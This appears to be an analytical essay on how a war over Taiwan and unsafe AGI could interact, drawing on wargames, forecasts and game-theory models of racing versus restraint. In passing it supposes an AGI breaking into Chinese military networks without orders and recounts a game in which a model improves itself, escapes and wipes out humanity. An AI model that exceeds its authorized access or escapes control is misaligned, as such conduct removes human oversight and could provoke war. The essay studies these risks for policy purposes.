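In fall 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan set in May 2026. A bipartisan group of staffers and China experts in Washington played senior Chinese military leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account by a journalist who took part, describes how the game came close to all-out war. The game illustrated the danger that a defensive system using AI could make a military crisis escalate out of control.

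A war started by a misfiring missile battery would be only one of the two disasters, because the battery is not AGI. Both would occur only if the war led to unsafe AGI or the original failure involved a far more capable AI.

The second case might start with an American AGI breaking into Chinese military networks without orders, much as a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. China's leaders would probably assume that Washington was preparing to fight. They might strike American bases, or move against Taiwan while they still could. In this case the unsafe AGI would come before the war, and preventing the war would depend on persuading Beijing that the break-in was an accident.

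That would be hard to do quickly. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on a related problem, a cyberattack by AI agents. Participants wanted tools for rapidly analyzing AI systems and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis. With such tools, American officials might work out within hours what had happened. They would still have to admit that they had lost control of an AGI, and Beijing would have to believe them, even though a government that had ordered the attack would also have good reason to blame the AI.

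A breakthrough could start a crisis even if nothing malfunctioned. CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to having it, only one has it, and both have it. The country that is behind would have the most reason to attack in the second and third phases. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. China might then miss a real breakthrough or respond to a false rumor of one.

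CNAS also advises Washington to conduct an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. These precautions may be sensible, but Chinese officials can read the advice, and they would naturally suspect sabotage if a Chinese data center then caught fire during a tense week in the Taiwan Strait. The two governments would need to talk before either retaliated. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, which could help if both sides were already in the habit of using it.

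### Wider hostility causes both

The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan in addition to those over Ukraine and Iran. China benefits because the United States has forces committed elsewhere and has moved missile defenses from South Korea to the Gulf. China takes Taiwan, and economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble. By 2030 or earlier, Chinese companies lead the world in AI.

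The post does not say whether Chinese AI would be safe. If the hostility had also ended scientific exchanges and convinced Beijing that safety rules were an American trick, a Chinese company might deploy AGI without adequate tests, even though the war had not caused it to do so. A commenter on the post described another possibility, in which China catches up in compute by cutting off America's supply, leaving neither country with a lead that would give it time to fix a dangerous model.

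Another reader thought that a world war would hold back AI in both countries, because trade between them would collapse and cyberattacks or electromagnetic weapons could destroy the power grids that data centers need. This is plausible in a world war but much less likely in the fairly short conflicts that most studies of Taiwan describe.

If hostility causes both disasters, persuading China to call off a blockade would do little to make AGI safer. Governments would have to improve their relationship, which could take years. In the other scenarios, a single well-timed decision might be enough to prevent both disasters.

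### What players do in race games

The largest body of evidence about how people might behave in these scenarios comes from the role-playing game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, they negotiate and then choose actions, some of them secret. Teams unlock more advanced AI through research. When a team deploys the most advanced kind, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

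In the games, global stability started at 7 out of 10 and typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, someone used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centers and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy their AI quickly.

No team in any of the games delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players were already worried about AI safety before they played. This is perhaps the most troubling result, but the players knew that the game was about to end and that, unlike a real president, they would not have to live with the consequences.

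Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and each had to roll for safety. One failed roll could spoil the outcome for everyone, so a war that left the United States and China evenly matched could be dangerous partly because both then rushed to launch.

The facilitators described Taiwan as often important but not decisive. China seized TSMC's plants in about a third of the most recent games, but losing the chips slowed AI development without stopping it. Disruptions to the chip supply also made the teams trust each other less.

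Games went better when players paused before reaching AGI and checked that their systems were safe, or when they negotiated early and promised that both democratic and authoritarian governments would survive. Agreements that players drafted under pressure near the end usually failed. Even in the few games with a deal to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one side usually cheated. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried that fear of a rival's AI could start a war.

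TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session of a game in Paris, whose 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. No team spent anything on safety that turn. In 2027 in the game, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

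Racing increased both dangers in that session, but the unsafe AI resulted from the players' decision to neglect safety, not from a war over Taiwan. The greater risk of invasion came from the moderator's judgment of how China would respond, so it is better evidence of what the moderator believed than of what China would do.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have a narrower purpose, which Girven of RAND describes as preparedness rather than prediction. Participants spend two hours advising a simulated national security adviser on a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first wanted a more aggressive response. This supports the argument that conflict is more likely when people believe getting there first would be decisive, though the evidence covers only Americans giving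 advice.

### Why games do not give the odds

The one-in-three rate of Chinese invasions is uncertain even as an estimate of what happens in games. If 15 recent games had included five invasions, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62% because of sampling error alone. War on the Rocks notes that most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and the people who decide what happens.

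A thousand more games would narrow that range, but it still wouldn't be a forecast for the real world. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they expected in order to surprise the players, though real progress turned out to be surprisingly close to the game's. They also assumed that advanced AI was dangerous. People who doubt this would write different rules, and their games would end in catastrophe less often.

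The players were also unusual in that most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI. Players on the Chinese team tended to take safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government, and more seriously than those playing the companies. This may be true of China, but it could just be how Western players imagine the Chinese Communist Party.

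The same researchers helped design the games, ran them and wrote the study. They filled in a standard report for only 17 of the games, so much of the evidence comes from three people's memories. They acknowledge these limits.

Games are better evidence about how people reason. War on the Rocks argues that much of their value comes from learning why players made their decisions, which the players can explain afterward. In Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind tended to feel justified in attacking if nobody had promised to respect its independence. Researchers could look for the same reasoning in Chinese military journals or records of past crises.

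Governments have run games with much better-informed players. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that starting in 2022, officials met in the White House Situation Room to plan for AGI and played possible American and Chinese actions against each other. The details are classified.

### Forecasts of each disaster

Forecasters estimate the chance of a war over Taiwan, though they often ask about slightly different events. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes figures from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. At some point between mid-2025 and mid-2026, traders there put the chance of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay's author thought the first figure was a bit high and had bet against it.

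Metaculus, another forecasting site, combines its users' predictions. Its page for *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan* (casens, 2022) also listed a forecast from 90 people, who put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

For AI, the best-known probabilities are personal guesses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a Wikipedia list of prominent people's estimates for human extinction from loss of control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says 50%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, says zero. Amodei's 10–25% also includes deliberate misuse. Dan Hendrycks raised his estimate from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023, so the date of a guess matters.

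A 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute asked a clearer question: how likely is AI to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100? The median specialist said 12%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, said about 2%. But as *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* points out, the tournament's forecasts of AI abilities that came due in 2024 and 2025 were all too low. Its forecasts of AI risk may therefore also be out of date.

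| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecaster and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | End of 2027 | 22% | Manifold, between mid-2025 and mid-2026 |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 37% | Manifold, between mid-2025 and mid-2026 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| China controls at least half of Taiwan | Before 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
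| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 12% | Specialists, 2022 |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | 2% | Superforecasters, 2022 |
| AI catastrophe | None | 0% to 50% | LeCun, Amodei and Hinton |

The forecasts for Taiwan have also aged. If the market's probability of an invasion was 22% with two years left and the risk was constant, the probability after one peaceful year would be about 12%. Newer evidence could raise or lower that figure.

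### Combining the forecasts

There seems to be no public forecast of the chance of both a war over Taiwan and unsafe AGI, or of the chance of one given the other. Separate forecasts of the two events do not narrow down these probabilities much. The table below uses the 37% chance of an invasion before 2030 and treats each AI estimate as if it had the same deadline. The lowest and highest possible figures come from the Fréchet bounds.

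| AI estimate | Lowest chance of both | If independent | Highest chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Superforecasters, 2% | 0% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Amodei's upper figure, 25% | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| Hinton, 50% | 0% | 18.5% | 37% |

So the chance of both disasters could be anything from zero to 37%, depending on which estimates one accepts and how the two risks are related. Using the 70% chance of a blockade before 2035 instead of the chance of an invasion, together with Hinton's 50%, would raise the lower limit to 20%, because the two figures add up to 120%. But a blockade is not necessarily a war, and Hinton's estimate has no deadline.

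Different deadlines alone can make the product of two forecasts meaningless. Multiplying the 37% chance of an invasion before 2030 by the specialists' 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 gives 4.4%. That is the chance of both before 2030 only if the two events are independent and all of this century's AI risk falls in those few years. If the AI risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, only about 0.65% would fall in any four years, and the chance of both would be 0.24%, about one-eighteenth of the first figure.

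The definitions do not match either. One Manifold market, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion*, counts an invasion only if at least 1,000 Chinese troops land on Taiwan's main island in an attempt to take it over. A month of missile strikes without a landing would be a war but would not count. AGI can likewise be unsafe without killing a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2030, and that companies will not know how to control it, might put the chance of unsafe AGI well above 50% and still expect most people to survive.

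A forecast of AI risk may already account for a possible war. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of unsafe AGI at 20% and the chance of war at 37%, and thinks a war would raise the AI risk to 30%. The AI risk without a war must then be about 14% for the average to be 20%. Using 20% as the risk without a war would count some of the danger from war twice.

If an AI killed everyone in 2028, China could not invade Taiwan in 2029, so a high risk of extinction from AI should slightly lower the forecast for a later war. Traders also have no reason to bet on extinction, because they would not be alive to collect their winnings.

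Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by estimating the chance of a war over Taiwan and the chance of unsafe AGI with and without that war, using the same definitions and deadline throughout. Their conditional estimates could still be unreliable. On Metaculus, three people put the chance that China would control half of Taiwan by 2030 at 63% if it invaded and 9% if it did not. Combined with Manifold's 37% chance of invasion, those answers imply a 29% chance that China will control half the island, more than twice the 13% in Metaculus's own forecast.

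A good conditional forecast can also be easy to misread. In another Metaculus question, 19 people put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China disavowed the use of force and 41% if it did not. Persuading China to make that promise would not necessarily reduce the risk by 31 points, because China would be most likely to make it if it already had no plans to invade. A forecast of unsafe AGI after a war would be just as ambiguous, unless forecasters also estimated how the risk would change if a ceasefire came in the first week.

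## What the joint probabilities imply for racing and restraint

From the American point of view, racing to AGI is better than restraint only if the harm it prevents by making Chinese domination less likely is greater than the harm it adds:

(fall in P(D)) × H(D) > (rise in P(W)) × H(W) + (rise in P(U)) × H(U) + (rise in P(both)) × I

D is domination by a China that keeps control of its own AI, and H(D) is the harm from that domination. As before, W is a war over Taiwan, U is unsafe AGI, and I is the extra harm if both happen. Each rise or fall is the change under racing relative to restraint.

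People who see a trade-off between war and AI disaster usually misjudge the rise in P(U), because they treat domination and unsafe AGI as a single AI disaster and assume that racing makes it less likely. In the invented example of this trade-off, the chance of an AI disaster was 20% under restraint and 12% under racing. Suppose the 20% consists of a 12% chance of domination and an 8% chance of unsafe AGI, and racing cuts the chance of domination to 2%. The total falls to 12% only if the chance of unsafe AGI rises no higher than 10%. If hasty development raises it to 20%, the total is 22%. Racing then makes both war and an AI disaster more likely, even though its supporters were right that it reduces the chance of domination by China.

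The trade-off argument also leaves out the term *I*, but this is usually a smaller mistake. If racing raised the chance of both disasters happening together by two percentage points, the value of *I* would have to be six times the harm from unsafe AGI to matter as much as a 12-point rise in P(U).

### Adding war to a simple example

Katzke and Futerman use hypothetical figures to show why a state might knowingly endanger humanity. In their example, the United States is about to finish building ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers equally bad whether China loses control of the ASI or uses it to dominate. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead because the 10% risk is smaller.

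It also leaves out war. Suppose that a war would be as bad as losing control, that the two risks are independent, and that a second disaster adds no harm. If racing leads to war with probability w, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − w). Racing becomes the worse choice when w exceeds 11.1%, because the chance of disaster then exceeds 20%.

Restraint could also carry a risk of war. China might attack Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Sarah Kreps thinks slow development prolongs a dangerous period of uncertainty. If the chance of war under restraint is 5%, the chance of at least one disaster is 24%, and racing is worse only if it brings more than a 15.6% chance of war. With or without that 5% risk, the United States could accept about 11 percentage points of added war risk from racing.

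Most people would probably survive a war over Taiwan, so it may be too harsh to count it as equal to losing control of ASI. Suppose instead that a war does 0.3 times as much harm, that the combined harm cannot exceed 1, and that racing brings a 15% chance of war while restraint brings none. The chance of losing control is 10% if there is no war and u if there is one. The expected loss from racing is then

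0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.7u)

The next table gives the loss for three values of u. It also gives the chance of war at which racing would become as bad as restraint, whose expected loss is 0.20.

| Chance of losing control if there is a war | Expected loss from racing | Chance of war at which racing and restraint are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (war disrupts the AI project) | 0.132 | 47% |
| 10% (independent) | 0.141 | 37% |
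| 30% (war makes developers careless) | 0.162 | 24% |

Racing is better in every row, so correlation alone does not refute the case for racing. With a 15% chance of war, restraint would be better only if war raised the chance of losing control above two-thirds. However, correlation does lower the highest chance of war that the United States could reasonably accept, from 37% to 24% in this example.

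The order of the losses would reverse if the 10% were the overall chance of losing control, averaged over futures with and without a war. The losses would be 0.144, 0.141 and 0.132, because the number of AI disasters would stay the same but more of them would happen in futures that a war had already damaged. So the implications of claiming that war makes unsafe AGI more likely depend on whether the claim is that the total risk rises or only that it is concentrated in wartime.

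The result is much more sensitive to the ordinary chance of losing control than to how much a war would raise it. If the risks are independent and racing brings a 15% chance of war, restraint becomes better once the chance of losing control passes about 16%, only slightly above the 15% that Roussel and colleagues assume for a country that races. Evidence that haste makes AGI somewhat less safe would therefore strengthen the case against racing more than evidence that a war would make AGI much less safe.

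### Assumptions that favor racing

The example assumes that an American ASI project would succeed before China's. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win a race, and nothing guarantees it will be the United States. If China won more than about 11% of the time despite American racing, the United States would do better to hold back, even with no risk of war. China might win that often, even though it has only a 20% chance of building ASI if the United States holds back, because an American race could make China try much harder.

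The example also assumes that Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk destroying humanity with the first atomic test. They call this position extreme and say their argument does not need it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, who fear that officials will instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

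A less extreme view than Compton's can also change the answer. If domination would do half as much harm as losing control, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of its ASI, the expected loss from restraint falls from 0.20 to 0.11, while the loss from racing without a war is still 0.10. With independent risks and a war that does 0.3 units of harm, racing is then worse than restraint if the chance of war is above 3.7%, compared with 37% when domination was as bad as losing control.

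IAPS argues that an American superintelligence that disempowered both countries would be no better for China than one the United States used to dominate China. On that view, an American success would be a disaster for China however safe the technology was, so Beijing would have just as much reason to start a preventive war even if Washington halved the chance of losing control.

### The trust dilemma

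In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States holds back and hopes that China does not build ASI. The comparison changes if each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. On this view, an agreement to hold back would collapse as soon as either country could break it.

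Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing create a trust dilemma instead. Each country would race if it expected the other to race, but would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the stag hunt has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither hunter gains by changing plans alone. Either both hunt the stag, which they prefer, or both hunt rabbits.

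Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff table that seems to list the two players' payoffs in the wrong order. The first number in each cell is usually the payoff to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, holding back is always better and there is no dilemma. The numbers match the paper's argument only if the first one is the payoff to the player who chooses the column. The American payoffs are then:

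| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that China holds back, American restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better when q is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so the United States would need very little trust in China to choose it.

The 11% figure depends on scoring restraint by one country alone only one point below a mutual race. Someone who thinks a Chinese monopoly on ASI would permanently end American independence might score lone American restraint at −40 instead of 0. The United States would then need to be about 84% sure of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that monitoring can be far from perfect because the required probability is always below 100%. The required probability is below 100% in any trust dilemma, but inspectors would have a much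 harder job reaching 84% than 11%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma in several steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because racing is dangerous, then lower the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

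At this point racing is still never worse than restraint. It gives the same payoff if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Restraint is then the better choice for each country if the other is more than one-third likely to hold back. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, so neither the one-third nor Katzke and Futerman's one-ninth is an estimate of how much trust the two countries need. But the steps do show that the dangers of racing may not be enough to make restraint attractive unless restraint also brings benefits of its own.

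### How two dangers can change the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which the size of the danger determines which game two countries are playing. Each country develops AGI either carefully or at an accelerated pace. The first to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. They have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but a careful country has a smaller chance, x, of beating a hasty one. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control, and instability between great powers.

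A country that accelerates while its rival is careful gains

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

and pays c. If g is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. The payoffs also imply that a country should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than g/c likely to be careful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, so g is 20. Analysts who study AI safety estimate that accelerating has an expected loss of 15 from unsafe AGI. Since 15 is less than 20, they conclude that both countries will race. Analysts who study Taiwan estimate an expected loss of 15 from war and reach the same conclusion. But the two losses add up to 30, which is more than 20, so careful development by both countries would be stable if each were more than two-thirds sure that the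 other would also be careful.

If racing raises both dangers, a government that considers them separately may wrongly conclude that restraint is hopeless. The confidence that restraint requires also depends on how the harms combine. Each country must be 80% sure that the other will hold back if the harms are capped at a total of 25, but only 50% sure if they make each other worse and total 40.

In the model, a country gains nothing by holding back alone. Once its rival accelerates, it incurs the loss c whatever it does, so being careful only reduces its chance of winning. The loss from disaster therefore doesn't affect its decision, as in Tan's model. This happens because Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty country creates the whole danger, which they acknowledge might be wrong. Two hasty projects create two opportunities to lose control, and two frightened governments may be more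 likely than one to mishandle a crisis over Taiwan. With the same invented numbers, if a second racer added more than 20 units of expected loss, holding back alone would be the better choice.

The countries also pay c only when AGI arrives, so the model leaves out the cost of a war that starts beforehand. A version in which they choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives can include that cost. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries receive some interim return. Mutual restraint is stable if

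((1 − p) / p) × (g − c) < r

where r is how much more a country receives in each round when both are careful than when it accelerates alone. Abraham and colleagues have the returns from gradual AI progress in mind, but a yearly risk of war would also affect r.

Suppose g is 20, c is 15, and accelerating adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a war that would cause a loss of 100 units. Ignoring other returns, r is 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is about 0.6, so restraint is stable. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 5, and each country would rather accelerate. Fear of war over Taiwan could therefore help restrain both countries while AGI is distant, but not when it is close. If accelerating also brought higher profits in the meantime, restraint would be harder to sustain even early on.

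Root, also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about the effect of time. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for the United States and China to sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Root finally adds shared dangers such as misuse, which reduce competition.

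The risk of war therefore has opposite effects in the two RAND studies. In Abraham and colleagues' model, instability is a downside of accelerating, so more of it favors restraint. In Root's, the possibility of a preemptive strike strengthens the incentive to compete. Both effects are plausible in the case of Taiwan. The prospect of losing two fleets could make leaders in both countries want to slow down. But if either country believed it could cripple the other's AI industry by striking first, it might not feel safe enough to slow down.

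### When it pays to pause alone

Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on ASI allows a country to benefit from pausing while its rival races. The important number is C, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely. If two states are evenly matched, a state should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ ½ × (v / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

It should pause even when its rival races if

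C ≥ ½ × (sv / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) − 1

Here v is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. s is the chance that a racing state's ASI is safe, which is 85%. B is the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is higher, a faster state is less sure of winning.

| Evenly matched states | Lowest C for pausing if the rival pauses | Lowest C for pausing if the rival races |
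|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (v = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (v = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (v = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race if C is below the lower figure, and both pause, without needing to trust each other, if it is above the higher one. In between, they face a trust dilemma. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing alone much more attractive, because a state is less likely to gain anything by racing.

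Katzke and Futerman's assumption that domination is as bad as losing control weakens the case for restraint in this model. If the winner takes all, the assumption makes C equal to zero, and both states race. With little uncertainty, a state's average payoff is 0.69 if it races while its rival pauses and 0.50 if both pause. The risk of war could close this gap, but the model has no separate outcome for war. If a war did as much harm as a safe win did good, racing would have to raise the probability of war by about 20 percentage points to close the gap. So under these assumptions, the case for restraint depends much more on war than on loss of control.

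The model is also more favorable to pausing than the paper's title suggests. One of the two states always builds ASI in the end, even if both pause. A state that pauses can still win, and it does so 18% of the time against a racing rival when the two are evenly matched and have little uncertainty. Pausing in this model is therefore more like developing ASI carefully than banning it.

The United States and China are not evenly matched. Suppose the winner would take all, there was little uncertainty, and the United States would win 88% of the time if both developed ASI at the same pace. The formulas for unequal states imply that the United States should pause whatever China does if C is above about 1.4. China should pause only if C is above about 3.6, even if the United States has already paused. If C were 2, the United States would pause and China would race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues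 call "subversion". Pausing would be rational for the United States, but the world would still face the danger from a hasty Chinese project.

Governments act on what they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger has grown since 2023, as scientists have signed warnings and governments have set up AI safety institutes. They also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence. It found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is good evidence about scientists and the American public, but much weaker evidence about the leaders who would have to order a pause. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

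### Holding back alone or together

Whether restraint is unilateral or mutual can matter more than the choice between racing and restraint. The probabilities in the next table are all invented. A war counts as 0.3 units of harm, unsafe AGI and Chinese domination count as 1 each, and the harms are added together.

| | War over Taiwan | Unsafe AGI | Chinese domination | Expected American loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
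| Both hold back | 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.065 |
| Only the United States holds back | 6% | 8% | 12% | 0.218 |
| Only the United States races | 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.120 |
| Both race | 12% | 12% | 4% | 0.196 |

The United States' expected loss is 0.196 if both countries race, 0.218 if it holds back alone, and 0.065 if both hold back. Supporters of racing who point to the danger of slowing down while China speeds ahead are comparing the first figure with the second, while critics who compare a race with an agreement are comparing the first with the third. The two sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about racing, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

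If China's choice does not depend on what the United States does, American restraint is better than racing when China is more than 29% likely to hold back. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a country's rival more likely to race, because the rival may conclude that it has to race to avoid domination or that mutual restraint is impossible. If China would certainly race if the United States did, American restraint would be better as long as it made China more than 14% likely to hold back.

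Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because they consider the case unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in leading AI systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many advanced models were openly available. If China is still not racing, the United States would raise its expected loss from 0.065 to 0.120 by starting a race. It would also risk drawing China in, which would raise the loss to 0.196.

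A small change in the AI risk can also make unilateral restraint the better choice. If the chance of unsafe AGI in a mutual race were 15% instead of 12%, the expected loss would be 0.226, and the United States should hold back even if it were certain that China would race. But that conclusion depends on the assumed 12% chance of Chinese domination. If American restraint let China develop AI that greatly improved its chances of seizing Taiwan, the risks of both domination and war could be higher than in the table.

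Unilateral restraint can also be temporary. The United States could delay a dangerous AI model for three months and resume if China sped up, giving up at most three months of its lead. Most of the race models leave out this option because they let each country choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a more realistic version, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. A short pause could also show Beijing that Washington was willing to slow down, though Chinese leaders might suspect that work was continuing in secret.

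A government can also reduce the dangers without choosing how fast to develop AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States try neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. It would focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, partly by making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. This would lower the probabilities in each row of the table without the United States having to predict which row it will end up in.

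## Measures that lower both risks and measures that trade one for the other

Governments and companies can change the risk of a war over Taiwan or of unsafe AGI without first deciding whether to race. A few measures would probably lower both risks, while others would lower one and could raise the other. In the table, "disputed" means experts disagree about the direction of the effect. The other entries are judgments about the most likely direction.

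| Measure | War over Taiwan | Unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls on China | Disputed | Disputed |
| Advanced chip plants outside Taiwan | Disputed | Little change in peacetime, higher during a war |
| Stronger defense of Taiwan without AGI | Probably lower | Little change |
| Threats to sabotage a rival's ASI project | Disputed | Disputed |
| AGI Rideout | Probably lower | Little change |
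| Verified limits on ASI projects | Lower if agreed early | Lower |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| One company's delay | No change | Slightly lower |

### Chip export controls

Supporters of export controls want to keep Chinese developers well behind, which would give American developers time to fix dangerous models if they chose to. Lifland, who wants to slow AI much more than most supporters, would also try to slow China down if it refused limits, because the United States could then go more slowly without losing the race. But the controls may become less effective over time. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push the country's companies toward self-sufficiency. If China stayed only slightly behind, it would also have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

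The effect of chip export controls on the risk of war is disputed. They leave China with less to lose if TSMC's plants shut down, but they could also help the United States keep a lead large enough to deter Beijing.

Washington can lift its chip controls in a day, but it can't take back a chip it has sold, and the chip will work for years. That makes the controls useful to trade for inspections of Chinese AI projects. So far the United States has not offered such a trade. It tightened its limits on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, which gives Beijing little reason to accept limits on its own projects. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the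 AI talks relate to the chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to address.

Chip tracking is less divisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep inventories of high-end chips and that the chips report their own locations. The main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, a goal China shares. The same records would help inspectors check compliance with a later agreement on ASI.

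### Chip plants outside Taiwan

Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make its own AI chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan. China could then no longer hope to cripple American AI by blockading the island. But the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, whose chip industry is said to protect it as a "silicon shield." Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the new American plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labor and water.

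The plants' effect on AI safety has received less attention. In an earlier invented example, a short war that ruined Taiwan's plants cut the chance of AGI to 60%, which lowered the chance of unsafe AGI from 20% to 18%. If plants in Arizona and elsewhere kept the chance of AGI at 75%, the chance of unsafe AGI would instead rise to 22.5%. New plants would protect the world from a ruinous chip shortage, but that shortage is also the main thing that might slow a wartime race.

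This is a reason to write the rules for testing AI in wartime before the new plants open, but a poor one for keeping the world's chip supply on one threatened island, since a shortage would hurt hospitals and carmakers as well as AI companies. Washington could also keep selling Taiwan weapons as US dependence on its chips falls, so that Beijing does not take the new plants as a sign that the United States is withdrawing its support.

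### Defending Taiwan without AGI

Sea mines, mobile anti-ship missiles and air defenses would make an invasion harder, and none of them needs a frontier AI model. Larger fuel stocks would help Taiwan endure a blockade and give diplomats more time to end it. These measures would give China no new reason to fear an American AGI.

These measures to defend Taiwan would do only a little for AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of unsafe AGI is 20% without a war and 30% with one. Cutting the chance of war from 20% to 10% would then reduce the overall chance of unsafe AGI from 22% to 21%. The case for these measures therefore rests almost entirely on preventing the war.

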